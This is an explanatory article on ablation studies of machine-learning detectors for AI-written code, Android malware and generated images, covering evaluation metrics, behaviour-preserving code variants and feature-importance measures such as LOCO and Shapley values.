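# Ablation Studies of Machine-Learning Detectors: Finding Which Input Features Drive Performance

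## What a detector is and what it means to ablate a feature

A detector here is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two kinds, such as harmless apps and malware. An ablation study removes one property from the detector's inputs and measures how much worse the detector then performs. Researchers run ablations because a high score shows that a detector works on their data, but not why it works. For example, a detector of AI-written code may have learned something deep about how language models program, or it may just be counting comments.

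Much of the evidence comes from three fields, the first of which is AI-written code. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024) took human solutions from three public collections of programming tasks and had four language models answer the same specifications in Python, Java and C++. They then trained classifiers to label each snippet as human or AI.

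Learning-based detectors for Android malware have a longer history. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, counted 158 papers that propose one. Later work most often uses Drebin, from 2014, for comparison. Drebin records which permissions, system functions and network addresses appear in an app's compiled code and its manifest (the file in which the app declares itself to the operating system), and fits a simple linear model to these features.

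Detectors of generated images are meant to distinguish photographs from the output of image generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied detectors trained on GenImage in *Fake or JPEG?*. GenImage is a public dataset of photographs and images from eight generators.

### Test data from the same source and from elsewhere

Researchers train a detector on one set of files and score it on a separate test set. Suh and colleagues used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for testing, and the remaining 10% for choosing settings. The test files come from the same pool as the training files, so both sets share any quirks of that pool.

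A detector can do much worse on data from a source it wasn't trained on. The best detector tested by Suh and colleagues reached an average F1 (a summary score, explained below) of 82.55 out of 100 on the collection it was trained on, but only 43.21 on the other collections. Its accuracy on those was 52%, about what random guessing would get with two classes of equal size. Grommelt and colleagues saw the same pattern in image detectors, which had near-perfect accuracy on the generator that supplied the training pictures and poor accuracy on most others. The detectors transferred better between generators whose pictures had similar dimensions, which raised the suspicion that they relied partly on image size.

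For malware detectors, test data from another source often means apps from a later period. Tegegn and Rubin trained detectors on two years of apps and tested them on apps from the next two, and F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. In *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2026) reimplemented 18 older detectors, ran them on one balanced dataset of 124,000 apps, and found that accuracies above 98% were still possible. The two studies used different apps and different metrics, so time may not be the only reason their results differ. A figure like 98% is hard to interpret without knowing where the test data came from.

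### Precision, recall, F1, AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR

Suppose a detector has to catch the AI-written files, the positive class, in a test set of 100 AI-written and 100 human-written files. It flags 90 files, 80 of them AI-written and 10 human-written.

- Precision is the share of flagged files that are really AI-written: 80/90, or 89%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of AI-written files that the detector caught: 80/100, or 80%.
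- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human files that it flagged by mistake: 10/100, or 10%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which here comes to 0.84. It punishes imbalance: a precision of 100% with a recall of 10% gives an F1 of 0.18, not the 0.55 of an ordinary average.

F1 depends on which class counts as positive, which matters for ablations. A detector that labels all 200 files as AI has an F1 of 0.67 with AI as the positive class and 0 with human as the positive class. Suh and colleagues therefore report the mean of the two, which is 0.33 for such a detector. GPTSniffer, an earlier code detector, scored almost exactly that on several of their test sets because it labeled every file in them as AI-written.

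F1 also depends on the mix of classes. If the same detector from the example, with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 10%, is given 900 human files instead of 100, it flags 90 of them by mistake. Precision falls to 80/170, or 47%, and F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.59. When Tegegn and Rubin moved from equal classes to nine harmless apps for every malicious one, F1 fell by 19.7% on average. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring class imbalance among the field's standard pitfalls and calls it the "base rate fallacy". F1 scores from before and after ablation are comparable only if the class mix stayed the same.

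Most detectors output a score for each input and flag the input if its score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without a chosen threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains that the area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three AI-written files score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two human files score 0.5 and 0.3, the AI-written file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

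A detector can rank inputs well but have a useless threshold. In *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI-image detection, one detector has an AUROC of 0.81 but a recall of 12%, because it scores almost every image, real or generated, below the threshold. Another detector has the second-best F1 on the same images, 0.68, but flags 59% of real photographs as generated.

False alarms are usually the limiting factor when people deploy a detector. A company that scans 10,000 harmless apps at an FPR of 5% gets 500 false alarms. This is the reason for reporting TPR at 1% FPR, which is the share of positives that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of negatives. With 1,000 human files and 200 AI-written ones, 10 human files score above that threshold. If 60 AI-written files do too, the TPR is 30%. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that antivirus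 vendors favour measures of this kind, and shows that a detector with a larger area under the curve can be worse at low FPR. The measure needs a lot of data. One of the test sets of Suh and colleagues holds 33 files, so 1% of its human files is less than one file.

The apparent result of an ablation can depend on the metric. Suppose stripping comments lowers every file's score by 0.3, and many AI-written files drop below a fixed threshold. Recall falls sharply, but AUROC does not change because the files stay in the same order.

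### What a feature is, and two ways to remove one

A feature is a property of the input that a person can name, such as the comments in a program, the permissions an app requests, or the compression of an image. A single pixel or a neuron inside the detector does not count. For code, *AICD Bench* (2026) gives a reasonable list in a prompt that asks a language model to judge authorship: naming style, comment density, type annotations, tidy layout, and boilerplate. *Droid* (2025) computed 733 statistics per snippet, and variable name length and comment density ranked high in every version of its task.

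Some detectors take a table as input, with one row per example and one column per feature. In Drebin, each app is a row of ones and zeros. To ablate a permission, a researcher deletes its column and retrains the detector. This takes little work and cannot break the app, which stays unchanged. But other columns may hold the same information. The feature table in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) has columns for lines of code, lines of comment and the ratio of comment to code. If a researcher deletes the comment count, a classifier can still compute it from the other two.

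The alternative is to remove the feature from the raw input before computing anything from it. Stripping the comments from a source file changes the count, the ratio and everything else that depends on them together. This is the only option for many detectors, because they take code, pixels or bytes directly as input and have no column to delete.

Suh and colleagues could not test the effect of comments by removing a single feature. They began with a table of 30 code measurements and dropped those that overlapped too much with the rest, and none of the eight that remained measured comments. Their best detector did not use the table. It used an embedding, a list of numbers that a pre-trained model computes from the program's syntax tree, and no single number in that list represents comments. So they edited the programs, deleting comments in one version and giving variables or methods uniform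 names in others. The edits had to preserve each program's logic. They left blank lines alone because a syntax tree does not record them.

### Ablating inputs and ablating models

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means removing organs, growths or harmful tissue, according to the tutorial site Baeldung. Experimenters later removed parts of animals' brains to see how behaviour changed. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, with bringing the term to technical systems, where it meant removing a component to see how performance changed. Newell did so in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems.

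That ancestry explains why most papers with an "ablation study" remove parts of a model, such as a layer, a module or a training trick. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then disabled its units one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network unable to recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Hütten and colleagues did something similar to much larger networks that locate objects in pictures (object detection, a different task from telling two kinds of input apart). Experiments like these show which parts of a network its performance depends on, but not which properties of the input.

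*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) treats ablating input features as a separate use of ablation with two purposes. One is to find out which parts of the input a model needs, and the other is to check that it does not use parts it should not. For example, researchers mask the object in a photograph to see whether a classifier relies on the background.

### Three questions about a feature

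Saying that a feature "matters" to a detector may mean that the feature carries information about the label in this dataset, that this trained detector uses it, or that it would help on data from elsewhere. One of these can be true without the others, and a good deal of confusion in this literature comes from testing one and reporting the result as evidence for another.

GenImage illustrates the difference between a feature that predicts the label and one that a detector uses. Its photographs are JPEG files, which carry traces of lossy compression, and its generated pictures are PNG files, which do not. Compression traces therefore strongly predict the label in that dataset, which is clear from how it was assembled, without testing any detector. Only an experiment on a particular detector can show whether it uses those traces. A detector that does could fail outside the dataset. Social media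 platforms routinely compress uploads, so generated pictures shared there acquire JPEG traces too, and a detector that had learned to equate JPEG with "real" would misclassify them.

A detector can also miss information that is there. Suh and colleagues kept the number of blank lines in their final table, so a classifier trained on the table could use any information that number carries about authorship, but their syntax-tree detector could not.

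The malware studies show that a dataset can contain information that has little to do with what the detector is meant to detect. VirusShare, a widely used repository, holds only malware, so Tegegn and Rubin had to take harmless apps from another collection, AndroZoo. Detectors scored higher on that mixture than when both classes came from AndroZoo, probably because the two collections differ in ways unrelated to whether an app is malicious. Those differences wouldn't help a detector judge new apps on a phone. Even a feature that is related to the label may not work the same way on other data. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, the difference in comment lines between human and AI code ranges from negligible to large, and its direction varies between comparisons.

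Researchers use four main designs to test how much a detector's performance depends on a feature. In a retraining ablation, they remove the feature from every input, train a new detector and compare its score with the original's. Statisticians call the difference leave-one-out importance. In a fixed-detector test, they change the feature in the test inputs without retraining the detector. For a feature-only baseline, they train a classifier on the suspected feature alone and measure its performance. In an equalising experiment, they give the feature the same distribution in both classes, for instance by compressing generated pictures the way the photographs were compressed, and then retrain the detector.

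## How variants of an input are made without changing what it does

Retraining ablations, fixed-detector tests and equalising experiments all need altered copies of the inputs. For programs, the copy is usually a behaviour-preserving variant, which does the same thing as the original but lacks one feature or has a standardised version of it. Few features can be changed this way. Of the 30 code measurements that Suh and colleagues collected, only four describe things they could change without altering a program's logic: comment lines, variable names, method names and blank lines.

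### From a source file to a variant

A script that deletes comments by searching for comment symbols can easily make mistakes, because two slashes begin a comment in Java but mean integer division in Python, and in both languages they also appear inside quoted web addresses. A parser avoids such mistakes by turning the file into a syntax tree, whose nodes stand for constructs such as a function definition, an assignment or a comment. Suh and colleagues used Tree-sitter, which can parse many programming languages. Its grammars list the tokens that may appear anywhere in a file, usually whitespace and comments, according to its documentation. Comments, unlike blank lines, get their own nodes in the tree.

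Making a variant then takes five steps.

1. Parse the file. Files with syntax errors need a rule of their own. Suh and colleagues discarded them. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether language models recognise their own code and rewrote 3,084 Python solutions for the purpose. Four did not parse, and from those they stripped only the comments and docstrings.
2. Find the nodes that carry the feature. Their names differ between languages. Suh and colleagues looked for variables under "assignment" and "typed_parameter" nodes in Python, "local_variable_declaration" in Java and "init_declarator" in C++.
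3. Delete the nodes, or rename what they contain. Suh and colleagues numbered variables var_1, var_2 and so on, and functions func_1, func_2 and so on.
4. Leave alone any name that something outside the file depends on. Java and C++ programs start at a function called main, and Python runs the method `__init__` whenever it creates an object of a class, so Suh and colleagues kept such names. Barkhordar and Thapa also kept imported names, built-in functions, attributes, and the top-level function names that the tests call.
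5. Write the code out again. One way is to cut or replace only the characters that belong to the chosen nodes. The other is to generate fresh text from the edited tree, which also replaces the author's layout.

### One function in several versions

This Python function counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many numbers are even."""
    total = 0

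    for n in numbers:
        # an even number leaves no remainder
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Deleting every comment node gives this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many numbers are even."""
    total = 0

    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The English sentence in triple quotes is still there because it is a docstring, Python's standard way of documenting a function. The parser treats docstrings as strings, not comments, so a filter for comment nodes misses them. The code editor Zed makes the same distinction when colouring Python files. In a change titled *python: Highlight docstrings for classes and modules*, its rules match a docstring as a string inside an expression statement and match comments separately. Suh and colleagues describe removing only nodes of the types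 "comment" and "block_comment", so their Python variants probably kept any docstrings, and the 3.8 points of F1 that their detector lost may understate how much all the explanatory text contributed to its performance.

Removing docstrings takes an additional step. To get comment-free Python for training language models, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, parsed each file with Python's `ast` module, which drops comments, and then deleted every string that stood alone as a statement. A function whose body is only a docstring then becomes a syntax error unless the script inserts a placeholder statement, and a program that prints its docstring as a help message behaves differently.

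Uniform variable names give this:

```python
def count_even(var_1):
    """Return how many numbers are even."""
    var_2 = 0

    for var_3 in var_1:
        # an even number leaves no remainder
        if var_3 % 2 == 0:
            var_2 += 1
    return var_2
```

The docstring still contains the original name `numbers`, so this variant hides the names less well than it seems to. Renaming the parameter can also break other code, because a caller that writes `count_even(numbers=[1, 2])` uses a name that no longer exists.

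To make function names uniform, the script changes only the first line of this example, to `def func_1(numbers):`. In a longer file, it also has to change every call to the function, including recursive calls. Any test that calls `count_even` fails unless the researcher changes the name there too.

Generating fresh text from Python's `ast` tree gives a reformatted version:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
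    """Return how many numbers are even."""
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The blank line is gone, as intended, but so is the comment. If a detector did worse on this version, nobody could tell whether the layout change or the missing comment caused the drop. Testing layout alone requires a formatter that keeps comments.

Python limits how far reformatting can go, because indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a function. For this reason, *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) left Python out of an experiment that removed indentation, spaces or line breaks one at a time to measure how formatting affects language models. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a paper on a detector of AI-involved code, used two levels of clean-up. The "soft" level unifies line endings, strips spaces at the ends of lines and collapses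 runs of blank lines. It is safe in almost any language, except when the whitespace is inside a multi-line string. The "hard" level removes all indentation and every blank line, so a Python file no longer runs. The detector can still score the file because it reads it as text, but some of any change in score may come from the code being broken.

### What "same behaviour" means and how researchers check it

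Two programs behave the same if they produce the same output for every input. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with a function A(x, x′) that equals 1 if programs x and x′ are equivalent and 0 otherwise. A transformation T preserves behaviour if A(x, T(x)) = 1 for every program x.

No algorithm can compute A for all programs. For any program P and any input, we can write a program Q that runs P on that input and then returns 1. Q is equivalent to the program "return 1" if and only if P stops on that input. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Hooda and colleagues cite a more general result by Henry Rice from 1953.

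It may still be possible to prove that a particular kind of edit doesn't change what a program does. Deleting a true comment is harmless in nearly every language, because the compiler or interpreter discards comments before the program runs. Consistent renaming is also harmless if the script handles every scope correctly. In practice the danger is a mistake in the script, so researchers use several kinds of check to look for mistakes.

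The weakest check is that the variant still parses or compiles, which doesn't guarantee that it runs. Uchiyama and colleagues made a version of their data in which every name, including the names of imported libraries, became a random string of eight characters. The files parse as Python but would crash on the first import because no library has such a name. This was fine for their purpose, since they only needed text to train on.

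Running the program's tests is a stronger check that a rewrite hasn't changed what the program does. Barkhordar and Thapa reran the benchmark's tests on their rewritten solutions, counting a program as correct only if it passed all of them within five seconds. For all five models they checked, every program had the same result as its original. Comparing individual programs matters because the overall pass rate could stay the same if one program broke and another started to work. A program that failed both before and after is weak evidence either way, since it may now fail differently.

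Test suites cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt each rewritten C or C++ program and ran its test suite, then also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They fuzzed the original programs for 48 hours, recorded the outputs, replayed the same inputs on the rewritten versions, and kept only the rewrites whose outputs matched. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee, and added some manual inspection. They also checked that each program's known security flaw was still there. Ablations of malware detectors need a similar check, because a malware sample that no longer does any harm is mislabeled.

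These checks matter because published transformations often change what the code does. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) examined 39 C and C++ transformations that four earlier publications had described as preserving behaviour. They inspected up to 20 transformed functions for each and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code does. One renaming tool did not account for assembly code embedded in a C function. Another transformation moved the definition of a loop variable into the first loop, which left the variable undefined in a second loop that used it. Barkhordar and Thapa's own tool at first missed some names, and a later version broke imports inside functions. They fixed it twice and repeated the affected judgments.

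It also matters how many inputs an edit changes. Of the 16 correct transformations that Hort and colleagues kept, only four applied to every function in their test set, and some applied to just three. The 20 new transformations that Hooda and colleagues tested each altered between 11 and 840 of 1,000 programs without breaking them. An edit that leaves 95% of the files untouched can hardly lower a detector's score, however important the feature is, so a study should report the share of files that changed in each class.

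### Packed programs, recompressed images and paraphrased text

For compiled programs, researchers often use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small unpacking routine. When the packed file is run, the routine restores the original program and starts it. Malware writers use packing to hide code, but *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that it also has legitimate uses, such as faster downloads. The study packed both harmless and malicious test files with UPX, a common packer, which changed each file's behavior only by adding the unpacking step. The aim was to test whether detectors had learned to treat packing as a sign of malware, which was plausible because most of the packed files in their training data were malware.

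Packing hides only part of a file. Windows needs a readable header to load a program, and *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) notes that common packers leave certain other areas untouched. In one experiment in *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), every file in both classes was packed. The classifier still relied mainly on text strings and on byte patterns from digital certificates, which harmless files tended to have and malicious ones did not. Packing both classes prevents a detector from using packing itself to tell them apart, but it cannot show that the detector classifies files by what they do.

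Because a picture has no behaviour to preserve, researchers try to keep what it shows. Recompressing a picture as JPEG or resizing it usually leaves the scene looking the same, but it changes pixel values throughout and can blur or erase the fine patterns that some detectors use to recognise generated images. If such a detector does worse on recompressed pictures, it may have been relying on the file format, which the researcher meant to neutralise, or recompression may have damaged those patterns.

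Variants of a text must keep its meaning, which is harder to check than a program's output. No test suite can confirm that a paraphrased essay makes the same argument, and small shifts in emphasis or certainty are easy to miss. Barkhordar and Thapa also cite a 2024 study by Tripto and colleagues in which paraphrasing made a text's original author harder to identify and added the paraphraser's style. The paraphraser is often a language model, so a paraphrased human essay arguably no longer counts as human-written in a test of AI-text detectors.

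### How the rewriting itself misleads

Removing comments also shortens the file. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, docstrings and type annotations (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) and standardised the layout, the average solution lost between 16% and 58% of its lines, depending on which model wrote it. A detector that does worse on such files may have relied on comments, on length or on both.

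The edit can make length more informative. Barkhordar and Thapa compared pairs of solutions to the same problem, one by Claude Haiku 4.5 and one by GPT-5. Guessing that the shorter solution was Claude's would have been right about 67% of the time before the rewriting and 84% of the time afterwards. A detector retrained on such data could therefore rely more on length to make up for a feature the edit removed.

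Replacing variable names with uniform ones removes the words that programmers choose, but it still shows how many variables there are and how often each one is used. The example function uses var_1 to var_3, so it clearly has three variables. Giving them all the same name would hide the count, but it would also make the loop overwrite its own total.

A tool that regenerates code introduces its own style. In an example from Uchiyama and colleagues, a function that returns several values separated by commas comes out with parentheses around them that were not in the original. If a researcher regenerates only the AI-written files, a detector can learn to look for these parentheses. Regenerating the human-written files too prevents this, but the files then no longer look like code a person or a language model would write. A detector trained on ordinary code may perform worse on them for that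 reason alone.

Rewriting can also make different programs identical. Barkhordar and Thapa found that up to a third of the pairs in some comparisons were the same text after rewriting, compared with at most 2% before, and excluded those pairs from the scores. A detector cannot classify two identical files correctly if they have opposite labels. If identical files appear in both the training and test data, the detector can also score well by memorising them.

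Some edits change nothing that the detector uses. Removing blank lines, for example, would not have affected the syntax-tree detector of Suh and colleagues. Demirtaş, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar case in *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs*, which classified student programs by the strategy they used. When they replaced descriptive names with labels such as var1, one of their baselines gave exactly the same results as before, because its rules used only the shape of the tree. Similarly, Python's `ast` tree omits comments, so removing them would not affect a detector that used only that tree. A result of zero is certain in such cases, so it is not evidence that the feature is uninformative.

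Finally, an edit may remove leftovers from data collection along with the feature. Language models often wrap code in Markdown fences, the marks that set off a code block in a chat reply, and any fences left in the file identify the author. Barkhordar and Thapa found a subtler case in which one model ended 79 of its 257 answers with the wrong closing marker, leaving a stray line in the code. When asked which of two solutions was by that model, GPT-5 was right 72% of the time on those answers and 50% on the others. If an ablation happens to delete such lines, researchers will attribute their effect to the feature they meant to remove. Cleaning the data before measuring the baseline prevents this. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) applied the same fixed rules to all its data to remove code fences and tidy whitespace.

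### Control edits

Human and AI files should go through the same edit, in the training data as well as the test data if the detector is retrained, so that the editing tool's style appears equally in both classes. A useful baseline is the original data passed through the same tool with nothing removed. Comparing the variant with this baseline instead of the untouched files takes the effect of the tool's formatting out of the result. This works only if the tool can keep the feature being tested, which Python's `ast` module cannot do for comments.

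Another control is an edit of the same kind and size that should not affect the result. *NameTrap* (2026), a study of whether variable names can steer AI coding agents towards insecure code, compared names designed for the purpose with random and neutral names. Averaged over six agents, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with the designed names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. Random renaming can thus have an effect of its own, so the choice of replacement matters. An ablation of variable names could use the same design. If random strings lower a detector's score much more than neutral names such as var_1 and var_2 do, part of the drop comes from how strange the strings are.

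The control for comments has to separate the effect of their wording from the effect of their length. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of ways to test models of code, lists deleting, adding, moving and shuffling comments within a file. Shuffling keeps the number of comments and their total length the same but puts each comment in the wrong place. Replacing every comment with filler of equal length also preserves number and length, but removes the wording. If a detector performs as well with filler but much worse when comments are deleted, it was probably using the presence or length of comments and not their wording. A researcher can also match lengths between the classes by keeping only human and AI files that are about equally long after the edit, but this makes the dataset smaller and less typical.

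It also helps to measure how unusual the variants look, since that alone could confuse a detector. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) used 11 transformations and checked that they did not make code less natural, as measured by cross-entropy, a score of how badly a language model predicts a text.

The most direct way to check that a feature was removed is to try to predict it from the variant. A researcher records, say, whether each original file had comments, trains a small classifier to predict this from the comment-free versions, and tests it on files it has not seen. If the classifier does better than always giving the most common answer, the remaining code still contains information about whether there were comments. Otherwise, little trace of the feature is left, at least for a classifier of that kind.

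Renaming variables probably doesn't remove all the information their names conveyed. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, replaced every occurrence of a variable's name with the placeholder "var". They then trained a linear classifier to guess the original name, out of 15 common ones, from the internal representations of models trained on code. The classifier beat a baseline that only counted the words in the snippet. A variable that goes up by one on each pass through a loop is probably a counter, whatever its name, so a detector can recover some of what a name conveyed from how the program uses the variable. Renaming can't remove that information, because it comes from the behaviour that the variant has to preserve.

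## What a fall in performance measures in theory

Suppose a researcher strips the comments from every file, confirms that the programs still run, trains a new detector on the stripped files and finds that it is four points less accurate than the original. The fall measures only the part of the comments' contribution that the new detector could not replace using the rest of the file. The full contribution may be larger, because other parts of the file may carry some of the same information.

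### Leave-one-out importance as a formula

Let V be any performance score that is higher for better detectors, such as accuracy or AUROC. The leave-one-out importance of feature j is

LOCO(j) = V(detector trained on all features) − V(detector trained on all features except j).

The abbreviation stands for "leave one covariate out", covariate being a statistician's word for a feature.

The measured fall depends on how good the two detectors are. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, remove that dependence by comparing the best possible detectors. They take the highest score that any function of all the features could reach on the population the data comes from, and subtract the highest score that any function ignoring feature j could reach. When the score is accuracy, the best function is the Bayes classifier,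 which picks the more probable class given the input.

This ideal importance is never negative, because the functions of all the features include those that ignore feature j. An experiment that compares two trained detectors only estimates this importance, and the estimate can be negative.

### Squared error and correlated features

With squared error as the score, the formula shows exactly how correlation between features affects importance. Let Y be 1 for an AI-written file and 0 for a human-written one. The best prediction from all the features, m, is the average of Y among files with those features. Let m₋ⱼ be the best prediction without feature j. Importance is then the rise in the average squared error, where E stands for the average over the population:

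LOCO(j) = E[(Y − m₋ⱼ)²] − E[(Y − m)²].

To simplify this, write Y − m₋ⱼ as (Y − m) + (m − m₋ⱼ) and square it. The result is (Y − m)² + (m − m₋ⱼ)² + 2(Y − m)(m − m₋ⱼ). The last term averages to zero, because Y − m averages to zero among files with any given features. Therefore

LOCO(j) = E[(m − m₋ⱼ)²],

the average squared distance between the two predictions.

Now suppose that m is linear, so that m = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … for features X₁, X₂ and so on. Without Xⱼ, the best prediction puts in its place the best guess of Xⱼ from the other features, X̂ⱼ. All the other terms cancel, which leaves m − m₋ⱼ = bⱼ(Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ), and

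LOCO(j) = bⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ)²].

The importance of feature Xⱼ is its squared coefficient, bⱼ², times the variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained. If Xⱼ has variance 1 and is related to the other features only through a linear correlation r with one of them, the unexplained variance is 1 − r². The importance is then bⱼ² at r = 0, 0.19bⱼ² at r = 0.9, about 0.02bⱼ² at r = 0.99, and zero at r = 1, however large bⱼ is.

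Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this effect correlation distortion. They accept that zero is technically correct, since a model can predict just as well without a perfectly correlated feature, but they worry that readers will take zero to mean that the prediction does not depend on the feature.

The same two statisticians had earlier proposed a fix in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), which measures the importance a feature would have if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. In the linear case this equals bⱼ² times the feature's full variance, whatever the correlation. It is hard to estimate because it depends on predictions for combinations of features that the data hardly contains. For example, if every file with comments also has docstrings, the data can't show what comments would reveal without docstrings. In 2023 they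 recommended dividing ordinary LOCO by the unexplained variance as the simplest and most reliable choice.

### Three toy detectors

Toy examples with known answers show how much a feature's importance can differ from how informative it is by itself. In each example, the classes are balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a cue is a yes-or-no feature that indicates one of the two classes. A cue that is "right 90% of the time" is right for 90% of the files in each class.

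One detector uses two completely redundant cues, whether a file contains comments and whether its comment count is above zero. Accuracy is 90% with either cue alone or with both. Removing one cue therefore doesn't change accuracy, while removing both lowers it by 40 points, to chance.

Another detector has three cues, each right 90% of the time and independent given the label, so within a class, an error in one cue does not change the probability of an error in another. The best rule is a majority vote. All three cues are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so accuracy is 97.2%. If one cue is removed, the remaining two are both right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. When they disagree, the detector has to guess and is right half the time, so accuracy falls to 81% + 9% = 90%. Each cue therefore has an importance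 of 7.2 points.

Removing a second cue from this detector does not lower its accuracy, since a single cue is also right 90% of the time. But the second cue does carry information, because agreement between two cues justifies more confidence. AUROC, which measures ranking quality, reflects this information and falls from 0.991 with three cues to 0.972 with two and 0.900 with one. Accuracy falls only at the step from three cues to two, while AUROC falls more at the step from two to one.

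*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that log loss, also called cross-entropy, avoids this problem. Log loss penalises a detector more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the true class. For the best possible detectors, zero importance under log loss means that the feature adds no information about the label once the others are known. Zero importance under accuracy does not guarantee this, as the two-cue detector shows.

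In the last toy detector, the cues are informative only together. Suppose that human-written files have either comments or type annotations, never both, while AI-written files have both or neither, and that half the files in each class have comments. A detector that uses only one cue can do no better than guess, but one that uses both is always right. Removing either cue therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of an interaction.

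König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, turn these cases into a general formula for squared error:

LOCO(j) = what feature j predicts alone + interaction − dependence.

The interaction term is the part of the prediction that requires feature j and the other features together. The dependence term usually subtracts the predictive information that feature j shares with the other features. When cues are identical, it cancels everything that each one predicts alone. When the label is the exclusive or of two cues, neither predicts anything alone, so all of the importance comes from the interaction term.

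Dependence between features can also make a feature more useful alongside others than it is alone. In one of their examples, a student earns 4 exam points for doing the homework and 2 for attending a review session, and students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because students who attend are less likely to have done the homework, which exactly offsets the benefit of attending. Attendance improves the prediction once the model also includes homework, although the two features do not interact. A feature that looks useless alone can therefore matter in a full detector because of either interaction or dependence.

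This also happens in real data. König and colleagues predicted quality ratings for 6,496 wines from their chemical properties. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own but had an importance near zero, mainly because volatile acidity carries much of the same information. Residual sugar had one of the highest importances because of its combination with other features, especially density.

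### What Shapley values add and what they hide

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to features, researchers start with a detector that guesses, add the features one at a time, and record how much each one raises the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, over all possible orders of the features.

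With two identical cues, the first one added contributes 40 points and the second contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 20. With exclusive or, the first cue added contributes 0 and the second contributes 50, so each has a Shapley value of 25. With three independent cues, the first, second and third added contribute 40, 0 and 7.2 points, so each has a Shapley value of 15.7.

| Toy detector | Accuracy with all cues | Gain from one cue alone | Loss from removing one cue | Loss from removing all cues | Shapley value of each cue |
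|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical cues | 90% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Three independent cues | 97.2% | 40 | 7.2 | 47.2 | 15.7 |
| Exclusive or | 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

With Shapley values, a useful feature no longer gets zero just because it has a copy, and the values always add up to the detector's total gain over guessing. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines them from the best achievable score for every subset of features, so they can describe the data and not just one trained model.

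Sharing credit among correlated features can also be useful in practice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with Shapley values that spread credit among correlated genes than with Shapley values that credit only the genes the model used. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather include some that are only correlated with the true causes than miss a true cause.

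In the table, a cue with a Shapley value of 20 in one detector and a cue with a value of 25 in another look about equally important, but deleting the first doesn't reduce performance, while deleting the second reduces the detector to guessing. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that, under squared error, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO over all the smaller models. Averaging can hide such differences, since an average of 20 could come from 0 and 40 or from two values of 20.

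They also object that copies dilute the credit, since with ten identical cues in place of two, each would get only 4 points. A feature that plays no part in the formula that produced the outcome gets as much credit as one that does, if it is a perfect copy of it. They also question the axioms that make Shapley values unique. It is not clear why importance should add up when features interact, or why it should depend on many small models that predict badly and that nobody would use. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) study which variables predict how patients respond to a treatment. They note that Shapley values also shrink towards zero for a variable that is predictive only in combination with all the others.

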